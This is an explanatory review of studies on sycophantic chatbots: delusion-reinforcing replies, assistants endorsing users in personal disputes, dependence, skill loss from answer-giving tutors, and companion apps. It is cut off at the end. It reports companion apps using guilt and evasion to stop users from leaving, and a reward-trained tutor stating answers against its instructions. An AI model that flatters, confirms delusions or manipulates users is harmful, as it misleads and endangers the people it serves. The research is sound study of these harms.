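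Newer models often did better on these excerpts, although GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour in 15.6% of replies, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o and 86.2% for the original replies in the logs. The 86.2% figure is a poor baseline because the team had selected those excerpts for their harmful replies.

These experiments test one reply at a time. In *DelusionEval*, for instance, the next excerpt always continues with the original chatbot's message, so the test can't measure whether a model's correction of the user worked. Most tests also access the models through programming interfaces, and *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that researchers almost never test the apps people use, which may behave differently.

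### "AI psychosis" is not a diagnosis

News reports often call these cases "AI psychosis". *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) explains that psychiatry does not recognise this as a diagnosis, and the term overstates what clinicians have seen. According to Nicholls and colleagues, most reported cases involve delusions, often grandiose ones, and typically lack the hallucinations and disordered thinking of a psychotic illness such as schizophrenia. They prefer "AI-associated delusions", which leaves open whether the chatbot was the cause.

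A chatbot might produce a delusion in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, worsen one that had already begun, or just be where an illness first became visible. About 3% of people experience psychosis at some point in their lives, according to Dohnány and colleagues, so among hundreds of millions of users many will become ill regardless of any effect chatbots have. Delusions have also long featured the technology of their day. A classic 1919 paper described patients who believed a machine was controlling them, in one case through invisible wires attached to the bed. On this view, chatbots supply the content of a delusion that would have developed anyway. Even a chatbot that encourages a delusion may leave the person no worse off than one that argues against it, because contradicting people with delusions often does not help.

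Some evidence suggests otherwise. Reported cases include people with no psychiatric history, and a chatbot, unlike a radio, can agree with a person's particular theory and help develop it. *AI Psychosis* (2026) describes an experiment that varied the chatbot's behaviour in conversations with simulated users. Delusional language escalated much less when the chatbot took into account how delusional the user's messages had become.

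Illness and sycophancy could also make each other worse. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, which in the Bayesian example would mean giving each affirmation too high a likelihood ratio. The same flattering reply could then affect one user much more than another. This makes it especially hard to establish cause in an individual case, as the plaintiffs suing OpenAI will have to do. Dohnány and colleagues recommend that clinicians start asking patients about chatbots now, including whether a chatbot has confirmed beliefs that other people questioned.

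## Do agreeable assistants change people's judgement and make them dependent?

An agreeable assistant may also change how someone sees an ordinary quarrel. In recent experiments, people who consulted a flattering assistant were afterwards more certain that they were right than people who consulted a critical one. There is less evidence that agreeable assistants make people dependent, because most research on dependence has observed how people use chatbots without changing how the chatbots behave.

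### How often assistants take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models available in 2025, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o, with human advisers. The researchers gave each model 3,027 requests for personal advice that a professional columnist or a Reddit user had already answered. GPT-4o then labelled whether each answer endorsed what the person asking had done or planned to do.

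The paper's headline result is that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often" than humans did, but the counts in a 2025 preprint of the same paper show a much larger difference. Human advisers endorsed 39% of the actions, while the models endorsed 87% on average, ranging from 77% to 94%. The gap is 48 percentage points, and the models' rate is more than twice the human rate. If the models had endorsed actions literally 49% more often, their rate would have been about 58%. The headline figure may be an average of the percentage-point gaps in this test and two others, which were 51 and 47.

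Those rates cover only the answers that clearly endorsed or criticised the action. The researchers excluded the rest (57–86% of answers, depending on the model, and 68% of the human ones) because people labelling a sample could not reliably tell tacit approval from neutrality. Across all answers, the human advisers explicitly endorsed the action about 12% of the time and the models about 25%. The models still endorsed it about twice as often, but the gap shrinks from 48 percentage points to about 13.

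The second test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had ruled against the poster. One poster had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch because the park had no bins. Forum users said visitors should take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". On average, the models cleared the poster in 51% of cases, but they had to choose between two verdicts, and tossing a coin would also clear half the posters. A fuller test of bias towards the user would include posters whom the forum had cleared, to see how often the models blamed them.

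The third test used 6,560 statements about harmful behaviour, such as copying a supervisor's signature or lying about having sent documents. When the models took a clear side, they endorsed the behaviour 47% of the time on average, ranging from 22% to 71%. GPT-5's rate was 57%, but it took a clear side on only 8% of the statements.

### One conversation about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants read one of four disputes adapted from the forum and imagined being the author. In one dispute, someone announces a pregnancy to the family at Christmas, three weeks after a sister-in-law's miscarriage. Each participant read a reply that either approved of the author's behaviour or criticised it. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with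 GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to either approve or disapprove.

The table shows the difference between people who received approval and people who received criticism, on scales from 1 to 7. Making amends covered apologising, trying to improve the situation and changing one's behaviour.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
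| Imagined dispute, reply in a warm or a machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest when people discussed their own lives, perhaps because they already had firmer views about what had happened. People who had read criticism were also more likely to apologise or admit fault in messages to the other person in the dispute (75%, compared with 50% of those who had read approval).

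Neither tone nor the supposed source of the reply made a significant difference to these judgements. Participants trusted the reply more when they thought a person had written it, but its approval swayed them about as much when they thought an AI had. Labelling advice as AI-written would therefore probably not protect people from flattery.

Participants also preferred the approving assistant. After the live chat, they rated its answers 9% higher for quality than the critical assistant's, and rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher. Few seemed to notice the bias. In written reflections, 7% of those who had talked to the approving assistant and 8% of those who had talked to the critical one described it as objective or unbiased. In the second experiment, approval had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective. These people resemble the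 user in the Bayesian example who gives each affirmation too much weight.

The paper's title mentions dependence, but its evidence for dependence is participants' trust in the assistant and their stated wish to use it again, measured after a single conversation or reply. Wanting to use an assistant again doesn't by itself show dependence, since people also want to go back to a good doctor. Dependence would take much longer to develop and would need a different test.

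### Compared with what?

Ben Tappin objects in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (2026) that these experiments do not show whether using a sycophantic chatbot leaves people worse off, because that depends on what they would have done otherwise. Someone upset about a quarrel might have talked to a spouse or friend, or brooded alone, and a sympathetic friend may flatter as much as a chatbot does. The human advisers in the comparison of 11 models were columnists and strangers on the internet, who have little reason to spare anyone's feelings.

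The design of the live chat supports his objection. The researchers told the critical assistant to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. Few people would otherwise have consulted such an adviser. Participants who talked to it rated their own rightness at about 4.2 out of 7, compared with about 5.2 for those who talked to the approving assistant. Flattery may have raised the ratings, criticism may have lowered them, or both. Participants gave these ratings only after the conversation, so the data cannot show how much each contributed.

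Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. A later paper co-written by Cheng and Lee, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), did use a neutral assistant, which presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. The paper mentions an additional experiment in which 1,099 people had one conversation about a conflict. Those who talked to a sycophantic assistant did not blame the other person more than those who talked to the neutral one, and were no worse at taking the other person's perspective.

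This result suggests that criticism accounted for a good part of the original effect. It doesn't settle the matter, because blaming the other person is different from believing you are right, and a neutral reply that feels like approval would hide some of the effect of flattery. But the claim that flattery makes people less fair to others now looks less well supported than the claim that flattering and condemning assistants lead people to different conclusions.

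Tappin's point about friends remains open because Cheng and colleagues did not measure how participants' own friends would have replied. Their second experiment suggests that flattery works about equally well whoever seems to provide it, so if the user with the café plan would otherwise have asked an equally encouraging spouse, the assistant may have changed little.

His objection matters less for judging the effects of optimisation. Training on approval changes how an existing assistant replies, so the right comparison is between more and less agreeable versions of that assistant. The less agreeable version should be one a company might plausibly release, and the neutral assistant is much closer to that than the condemning one.

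### Three weeks with an agreeable assistant

The main experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues is the best evidence on repeated use, because it randomly varied how agreeable the assistant was and followed people for three weeks. The 1,364 participants were assigned either no assistant or a sycophantic, neutral or challenging one, all based on the same version of GPT-4o. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations with it, on topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics where the user had done or was considering something unwise, so that uncritical support could do harm.

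People with the sycophantic assistant ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral one, scoring 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The difference is small. A randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the sycophantic group only about 56% of the time. The two groups still spent similar amounts of time with other people.

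The researchers think other people seemed worse in comparison with the sycophantic assistant. Participants who used the neutral assistant felt more understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points. With the sycophantic assistant, the gap was only 0.13 points. This narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic assistant made participants expect that it would take slightly more effort for a friend, partner or relative to understand them. They were also more inclined to feel they had already discussed the problem enough.

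After three weeks, people who used the sycophantic assistant were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group. But the sycophantic assistant did not make people less intellectually humble, and their emotional well-being was no better or worse than with the other assistants. The effects on advice-seeking were no stronger in people with weak social networks, which is some evidence that they are not limited to isolated people.

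Another 500 people tried all three kinds of assistant, unlabelled, and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6% of them. These people tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose another assistant to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. A company that selected models by such choices would therefore tend to release the sycophantic one.

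### Does heavy use cause loneliness?

In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of ChatGPT. One, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang and colleagues, 2025), combined an automated analysis of conversations with a survey of more than 4,000 users. Emotional conversations were concentrated among a small number of users, and very heavy users tended to report more signs of dependence. The study observed people who had chosen how much to use ChatGPT, so it cannot show that heavy use made them dependent.

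The other was a randomised trial. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or on any topic the user liked). The trial did not vary how readily the assistant agreed with people.

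The best-known result is that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. But the researchers did not assign how long each person used it. Participants averaged about five minutes a day, and individual averages ranged from one minute to almost 28.

A lonely person may use a chatbot more because they are lonely. Fang and colleagues partly addressed this by adjusting for how lonely each participant was at the start. But that adjustment doesn't account for changes during the trial, such as a relationship that ends in the second week and leaves someone lonelier and talking to ChatGPT more. The link between heavy use and worse outcomes is therefore a reason for concern, but the trial's randomisation gives it no extra support.

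The randomised comparisons were less alarming. For the same amount of use, people assigned either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. Those assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but also less dependent, which is some evidence against the idea that intimate conversation makes people dependent.

Even these comparisons need care, because the assigned format affected how long people talked. They averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the more expressive, engaging voice. Adjusting for time spent therefore leaves out any harm a voice might do by keeping people talking longer. The clearest result of the randomisation is that the engaging voice increased daily use by about 40% compared with text.

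On average, participants became very slightly less lonely over the four weeks and socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain either change. Tappin describes other experiments that did have such groups. In one, 15 minutes with GPT-3 reduced loneliness about as much as 15 minutes with an anonymous stranger online, while watching YouTube or sitting alone with one's thoughts did not reduce it. Whether the chatbot appears to help therefore depends on what it is compared with, and such brief relief is compatible with harm over months.

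### Attachment and dependence over a year

A 2024 experiment assigned 89 people to use an AI for social and emotional purposes for at least ten minutes a day, while another 60 carried on as usual. After five weeks, the first group reported more attachment to the AI and thought it was more empathetic, but neither group had become measurably more dependent. The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a modest rise in dependence.

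*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) surveyed 114 of the participants a year later. The two groups no longer differed detectably. Problematic use, meaning use that is hard to control and interferes with the rest of life, averaged 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and only seven people scored above the midpoint. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because people with a mental health condition were less likely to complete the follow-up.

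Participants who reported stronger motives for using AI, whether for company, escape, entertainment or practical help, tended to report more problematic use a year later. What they used it for seemed to matter more than how often they used it. Using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties accounted for about half of the link between seeking escape and problematic use, and three quarters of the link between seeking company and problematic use. Frequency of use accounted for roughly a fifth of each link.

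This finding needs some caution because the two measures partly overlap. The problematic-use scale was designed to cover, among other things, turning to ChatGPT to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which is close to using it to manage feelings. The researchers also measured both at the same time, so they could not tell which came first.

Their data provide weak evidence against the idea that people who are already lonely go on to develop problematic AI use. Loneliness at the start of the 2024 experiment was almost uncorrelated with problematic use a year later (0.03), but loneliness at the follow-up was correlated with it (0.29). However, with 114 participants the estimates are imprecise, and some other trouble during the year could have increased both loneliness and problematic use.

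### What dependent young adults describe

*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. The 74 who considered themselves dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for the others, but their sessions were not significantly longer. A warning that appears after a long session could therefore miss many of them.

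Most of their accounts concerned ordinary tasks, and only five of the 74 mentioned companionship. They described turning to a chatbot first for almost any question and letting it handle schoolwork, decisions and emotions. One felt unable to decide anything without consulting it, and some thought their skills were fading. Agreement may still have contributed to their dependence. The dependent group typically reported that a chatbot's validation of their thoughts and feelings somewhat increased their use, while the others reported an effect closer to none.

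Even these 74 people tended to disagree with the statements on existing questionnaires for AI dependence. Milton and colleagues conclude that the questionnaires, which borrow from research on addiction, fail to capture what young adults experience. Alternatively, the participants may have used "dependent" loosely, to mean something like relying on a calculator. Someone who panics without a chatbot and someone who just finds work slower without it might give the same answer. The survey can't separate the two, and it doesn't show whether the chatbots' behaviour caused either.

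Interviews help answer Tappin's question of what the chatbot replaces. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who already used general-purpose assistants for emotional support. Most had started with practical tasks and drifted into personal ones, often without noticing. One realised only when they wondered "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?" For most, the chatbot filled gaps in other support, such as when no therapist was available or when they did not want to burden a friend with a worry. One participant could not afford therapy even at a reduced rate. Several worried about becoming dependent or hearing only their own side of a story, but kept using the chatbot.

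For someone in that position, the alternative to a flattering assistant may be no support at all, so the assistant could be a net benefit even if a less flattering one would be better. Outcomes probably also depend on the person. In *The AI Amplifier Effect*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 people in romantic relationships with AI. They argue that the chatbot intensifies whatever emotional state a user brings to it, which would explain why some find comfort and others get worse. Like the surveys, these interviews were observational, so they can suggest this explanation but not test it.

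### When users try to say goodbye

When a user says goodbye, some companion apps try to keep them chatting. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested six apps, including Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz. The researchers had a GPT model play a person chatting with the companion. After four replies, they sent a natural farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the response, collecting 200 from each app.

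The researchers sorted the manipulative responses into six tactics. In one, the companion implied that leaving would hurt it. In another, it asked questions that seemed to demand an answer, and in a third it carried on as if the user had never said goodbye. Because these conversations had no real user, the researchers could not tell from them whether anyone stayed longer or felt worse.

Optimisation could encourage such replies. Training on hearts taught Meta's assistant to say goodbye more often, and a reward for longer conversations, like Chai's, would favour replies that delay goodbyes if guilt or curiosity made people send one more message. However, the farewell test examined finished apps and did not compare versions with and without such a reward. A companion model could also have learned these replies from the fiction and online chats in its training data, where people often beg each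 other to stay.

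## Does an assistant tuned to finish tasks weaken its users' own skills?

People can come to depend on an assistant simply because it handles ordinary tasks such as schoolwork, as many young adults told Milton and colleagues. People get less practice at the tasks an assistant does for them, and a developer who rewards the assistant for finishing tasks does not measure the lost practice.

Suppose a student asks for help with a homework problem. A coat costs £60 after a 25% discount, so what did it cost before? The assistant could give the full solution: £60 is 75% of the original price, and 60 ÷ 0.75 = 80. Or it could point out that £60 is what remains after the discount, and ask what percentage of the original price that is. If the assistant gives the solution, the student copies down £80 and finishes in a minute. With only the hint, the student may work it out, but may also add 25% to £60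 and wrongly answer £75, or give up.

Suppose the solution leads to a correct answer 98% of the time and the hint 70% of the time, and the developer's reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The solution then earns 0.28 more on average. If the base policy gives solutions and hints equally often, training at β = 4 raises the share of solutions to 75%. The student who worked through the hint might do better in an exam a month later, but the reward doesn't include that. The student's skill is therefore one of the missing attributes that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell warn about.

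Rewarding an assistant for finishing tasks harms users' skills only if the reward makes it give away more answers and getting answers leaves people less able to work alone. Researchers have tested these two steps in separate experiments.

### Training a tutor on correct answers

In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to tutor a second model that played a student, using 10,000 maths problems. After each conversation, the simulated student attempted the problem several times, and the tutor's reward was the share of correct attempts. In some versions, the researchers subtracted a penalty if AI judges found that the tutor had given away the solution or otherwise taught badly.

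| Tutor | Gave away the solution | Rise in the student's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.3% of conversations | 11.3 points |
| Trained with no penalty | 89.5% | 36.2 points |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 25.1% | 30.9 points |
| Penalty of 0.75 | 10.6% | 25.3 points |
| Penalty of 1.5 | 5.4% | 21.2 points |

Training on correct answers alone made the tutor give away solutions three times as often. Tutors trained with little or no penalty for giving away the solution often stated the answer even when their instructions told them not to. In the coat example, a penalty of 0.5 would cut the average reward for the full solution from 0.98 to 0.48, below the 0.70 for the hint. Training with a penalty of that size kept most of the gain in the student's success rate, so the tutor had not needed to give away so many answers.

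The success rate is a poor measure of learning, because the simulated student still had the conversation in its context and could copy the answer. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that measuring real learning would need a delayed test, and that they have not tried their tutors on real students. But the experiment shows that rewarding task success can greatly change how an assistant treats a learner.

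### A school exam without the chatbot

The best-known evidence on the second step comes from a high school in Turkey. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave nearly a thousand students maths practice with or without GPT-4 and then tested them without it. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes four 90-minute sessions. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, then the students practised and took a closed-book exam with very similar problems. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

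Some classes practised with only their notes and textbook. Others had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT's. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had the correct solutions and common mistakes in its instructions, and was told to give hints instead of answers. The school had placed students in these classes at random.

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. In the exam, students who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower than students who had never had a chatbot, while those who had used GPT Tutor scored about the same as the group without one. Students without a chatbot averaged only 32 out of 100, so the 17% drop was about 5 points, or roughly a fifth of a standard deviation.

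The students' most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" It answered that question correctly only 51% of the time, so its mistakes could have caused the fall in scores. Bastani and colleagues think the main cause was students using the chatbot as a crutch. Their estimates imply that about two thirds of the fall would remain on problems where GPT Base never made a mistake, but this remaining effect is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The comparison with GPT Tutor can't separate the two explanations either, because GPT Tutor both had the right answers and withheld them.

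Students were poor judges of the effect. Those who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam when they had not.

### Adults who lost access to an assistant

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar while they worked through a series of problems. The researchers had given it each solution, so participants could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. The table compares this group's performance on those three problems with that of people who had worked alone throughout.

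| Task | People analysed | Solved after using AI | Solved after working alone | Skipped after using AI | Skipped after working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but people with the assistant could reach three by copying its answers. Exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people working alone and only 6 of the 191 with AI, so more of the weaker participants stayed in the AI group. The second experiment fixed this by testing participants before the assistant appeared. The gap in problems solved fell from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically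 significant.

The people who had used AI are unlikely to have forgotten how to do fractions in fifteen minutes. Those who worked alone had just practised, which would explain some of the gap, and the AI users may also have been less willing to make an effort. Pay did not depend on correct answers, so they lost no money by giving up. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes unaided work feel harder. They tested people immediately after removing the assistant, so the effect could have worn off within the hour.

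### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people learning something new. They asked 52 experienced programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had access to a GPT-4o-based assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

The programmers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a fairly large effect of 0.74 standard deviations. The difference is about 15% of the available points, though the paper gives 17%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, perhaps because the group without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them. Those with the assistant were not significantly faster on average, but they all finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without it did not.

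Some participants spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to the assistant. Four people who had it write everything finished in about 20 minutes and scored 39%. Another four, who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code, took 31 minutes and scored 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%, and two who had it generate code and then asked questions about that code scored 86%.

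These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. In the second fractions experiment, people who said they mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints. But people who had the assistant and ignored it solved 89%, while the group that never had one solved 77%. Neither of these last two groups used AI, so the people who ignored it were probably already more able or more motivated. The same could be true of people who ask for hints. The comparison between GPT Base and GPT Tutor is better evidence that the assistant's behaviour matters, because students did not choose which one they got.

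Cheating is another problem for such experiments. In one pilot study, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, so Shen and Tamkin switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. In the fractions and reading experiments, which also relied on online participants, the researchers only asked people not to use outside help.

### When AI improves learning

An experiment with ordinary ChatGPT found the opposite. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen half could use AI. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, that half scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, they were still 5.1 points ahead (0.27 standard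 deviations).

Students with AI were more likely to break the rules during the first test, which could account for up to a third of the immediate gain, but the gain a week later is harder to explain this way. Students who used AI to explain ideas tended to keep their gains, while those who had it write for them produced better essays at first but not a week later.

The subject may explain some of the difference from the Turkish results. Reading a clear explanation can teach someone facts about gene editing, but solving equations and finding bugs take practice. The time students spend studying also matters. Contractor and Reyes found that students with AI studied for as long as the others, but spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. These students were in a laboratory with little else to do, and Contractor and Reyes warn that students elsewhere may use AI to finish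 sooner, and so could learn more per minute but less overall.

Several tutoring systems have also done well. At Harvard, developers instructed a physics tutor to reveal one step at a time and encourage students to try each step first, and KQED reports that students learned more in less time. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026), Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues found the most promising results when they combined an AI tutor with a rule that students had to answer three questions in a row correctly. The gains on a later test were only marginally significant and were mostly on material the students had practised. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025) reviews a wider range of studies and similarly concludes that general-purpose chatbots can harm critical thinking when they lack such structure.

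### Evidence from schools and workplaces

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, a working paper by David Stromberg, Victor Lei and Yanhui Wu, used school records to follow 26,811 secondary students in China for 30 months. According to PPC Land, students who started using AI got 18% higher homework scores and spent about a third less time on assignments, but their closed-book exam scores fell by 20%. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years* reports that the full gap in entrance exam results took about two years to appear. The losses were concentrated among students whose very quick, high-scoring homework suggested that AI had done it.

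Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, draw a similar conclusion from 3.2 million records of students learning maths over ten years. These studies cover far longer periods than the experiments, but they didn't assign students to use AI. A student who is losing interest in school may both hand over homework to AI and do worse in exams. The Chinese study followed the same students over time, which removes the effect of fixed differences between them but not of changes such as a loss of interest.

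The evidence from workplaces is weaker. In a 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues, knowledge workers reported putting in less mental effort when they used generative AI. Such reports cannot show whether the workers had become worse at critical thinking, and people often use tools to save effort.

In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues examined doctors who perform colonoscopies and had begun to use AI routinely. Contractor and Reyes describe the results as consistent with deskilling. These results are closer to the loss of an established skill than those of the classroom experiments, in which people mostly failed to gain one. But the study was observational, so other changes at the hospitals could have contributed. The results also may not apply to conversational assistants, because the AI in the study marks possible growths on a video image.

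### A model of delegation and lost skill

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model how small early differences in delegation could grow. A user has a skill between 0 and 1 and hands a certain share of tasks to an AI. Both change over time:

change in skill = skill × (1 − skill) × [(1 − delegation) × (1 − skill) − Δ × delegation × skill]

change in delegation = κ × delegation × (1 − delegation) × [(1 − skill)² − (1 − AI's skill)²]

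In the first equation, the user gains skill by learning from their own mistakes and loses it through lack of practice, and Δ sets how fast they forget. In the second, (1 − skill)² is the average error in the user's own work, so the user delegates more whenever the AI does better than they do, and κ sets how quickly they adjust.

Suppose two users each start with a skill of 0.4 and use an AI with a skill of 0.5, with Δ and κ at the paper's default values of 2 and 3. The first user starts by delegating 10% of tasks. Their skill passes 0.5 while they are still doing most of the work, and they then rely on the AI less and less as their skill approaches 1. The second user starts by delegating 30%. Their skill peaks at about 0.43, below the AI's, then falls towards zero as they hand over everything. At first the second user gets better results because the AI does more of the work.

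Huang and Vishnoi prove that almost every starting point leads to one of these two outcomes, and that a more skilled AI makes the low-skill outcome more likely. The AI only has to be better than the user for long enough to cause that outcome, even if it never flatters or misleads anyone.

These conclusions depend on the model's assumptions about people. Skill disappears completely because the researchers assumed that unused skill decays to zero. The split into two extremes arises because users in the model respond only to the quality of the results. A user who always did one task in five alone, to stay in practice, would keep some skill. The researchers report that the overall pattern holds under several changes to the model, including one in which users learn from the AI's work, but they have not fitted the model to data on real users.

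The claim that AI leaves the user with worse results in the long run also depends on the assumption that anyone who keeps practising eventually becomes perfect. The second user ends up producing work at the AI's level of 0.5, but would have reached 1 with practice. If the user could never have overtaken the AI, delegation would have given better results throughout.

### Is it harmful to lose a skill nobody needs?

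People have often given up skills when a tool could do the work. Shen and Tamkin cite accounting software, which freed professionals from raw calculation to work on bookkeeping and tax strategy. If an assistant can always write the code, it may not matter that a programmer cannot write it unaided. Some of the programmers in the experiment may also never use Trio again.

This argument works best for skills that people use only to produce a result, and is weaker for skills they also need to check it. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing out of their quiz because syntax errors are easy to fix with AI or a web search. They tested whether people could understand code and find faults in it. The AI group did worst at finding faults, which they would need to do if the assistant made a mistake. Similarly, Bastani and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration recommended that pilots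 limit their use of autopilot because they need to be able to fly when it fails.

How much students need to check a tool's answers depends on how reliable it is. GPT-4 got about half of the Turkish school's problems wrong, so the need was obvious. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, so the need to check their answers is now, by itself, a weaker reason for students to learn maths.

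Liu and colleagues give a different reason, which is that some skills are needed to learn others. A calculator can add fractions, but a child who does not understand them will struggle with algebra. On this view, help that is harmless for an accountant could harm a twelve-year-old. A developer cannot tell from the completed task whether the help did harm, and a reward for completing it is the same for both users.

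### No experiment has varied the training and tested people

None of the experiments with people varied how strongly developers had optimised the assistant for finishing tasks. Most compared people with and without AI. The Turkish experiment compared two assistants, but they ran on the same model with different instructions. Its results suggest that giving hints instead of answers protects learning, but it did not test whether training tends to make assistants give hints or answers.

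Researchers changed the training reward only in the simulated tutor study, where the student was a language model. Together with the Turkish result, this study makes a plausible case that rewarding task success can harm learning. But commercial developers use many rewards and have not published how much weight they give to finished tasks, so nobody outside these companies can say how far their assistants have been trained to favour finishing tasks over helping users learn.

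Comparing older and newer models is a poor way to test whether this tuning weakens users' skills. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools many studies, found no significant difference between ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5 and on GPT-4. The two models differ in size, data and general ability as well as in training on human preferences, so this result does not show that optimisation is harmless.

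A direct test would be to train several versions of one model with different emphasis on task success, assign them to learners at random, and examine the learners without AI some weeks later. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) proposes regular "AI-off" tests to track whether people's own ability is rising or falling. The experiment should also let learners decide when to stop working, because an assistant that teaches well in a fixed half-hour could still leave learners knowing less if they use it to finish in ten minutes.

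## How often do harmful patterns appear in ordinary use, and do users like them?

Experiments can show that an assistant is able to distort someone's judgement, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. In the largest attempt to measure this, Sharma and colleagues used a language model to rate about 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. They found a severe risk of each kind of distortion in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate sample, risky conversations got a larger share of thumbs-ups than average. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, so the company was partly studying its own product.

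### Three kinds of distortion

The study looked for conversations that could distort what people believe, value or do. In the café example, the assistant distorts the user's beliefs if it confirms that the café cannot fail. It may distort their value judgements if they ask whether risking the family's savings would be selfish and accept its answer without question. It may distort their actions if it writes their resignation letter and they send it unchanged, even though the letter does not express what they would have wanted to say.

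A transcript seldom shows what someone really values or what they did afterwards, so the researchers rated disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation distorts a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They compare it to a doctor's power over a patient, which creates a risk of harm even if the doctor always acts well.

Each conversation was rated none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. For beliefs, the rating was mild if the assistant left a minor error uncorrected, and severe if it confirmed a delusion or made up information. For value judgements, the rating was moderate if the user regularly asked the assistant to decide right and wrong, and severe if the user trusted only the assistant's moral guidance. Faulty code and role-play that the user knew was role-play did not count as distortion.

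The researchers also rated four "amplifying factors", which they expected to make distortion more likely:

- authority projection, in which the user treats the assistant as a superior, sometimes calling it "Master"
- attachment, such as treating it as a romantic partner
- reliance and dependency, in which the user needs it to get through the day
- vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis or a recent bereavement

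### How reliable are the ratings?

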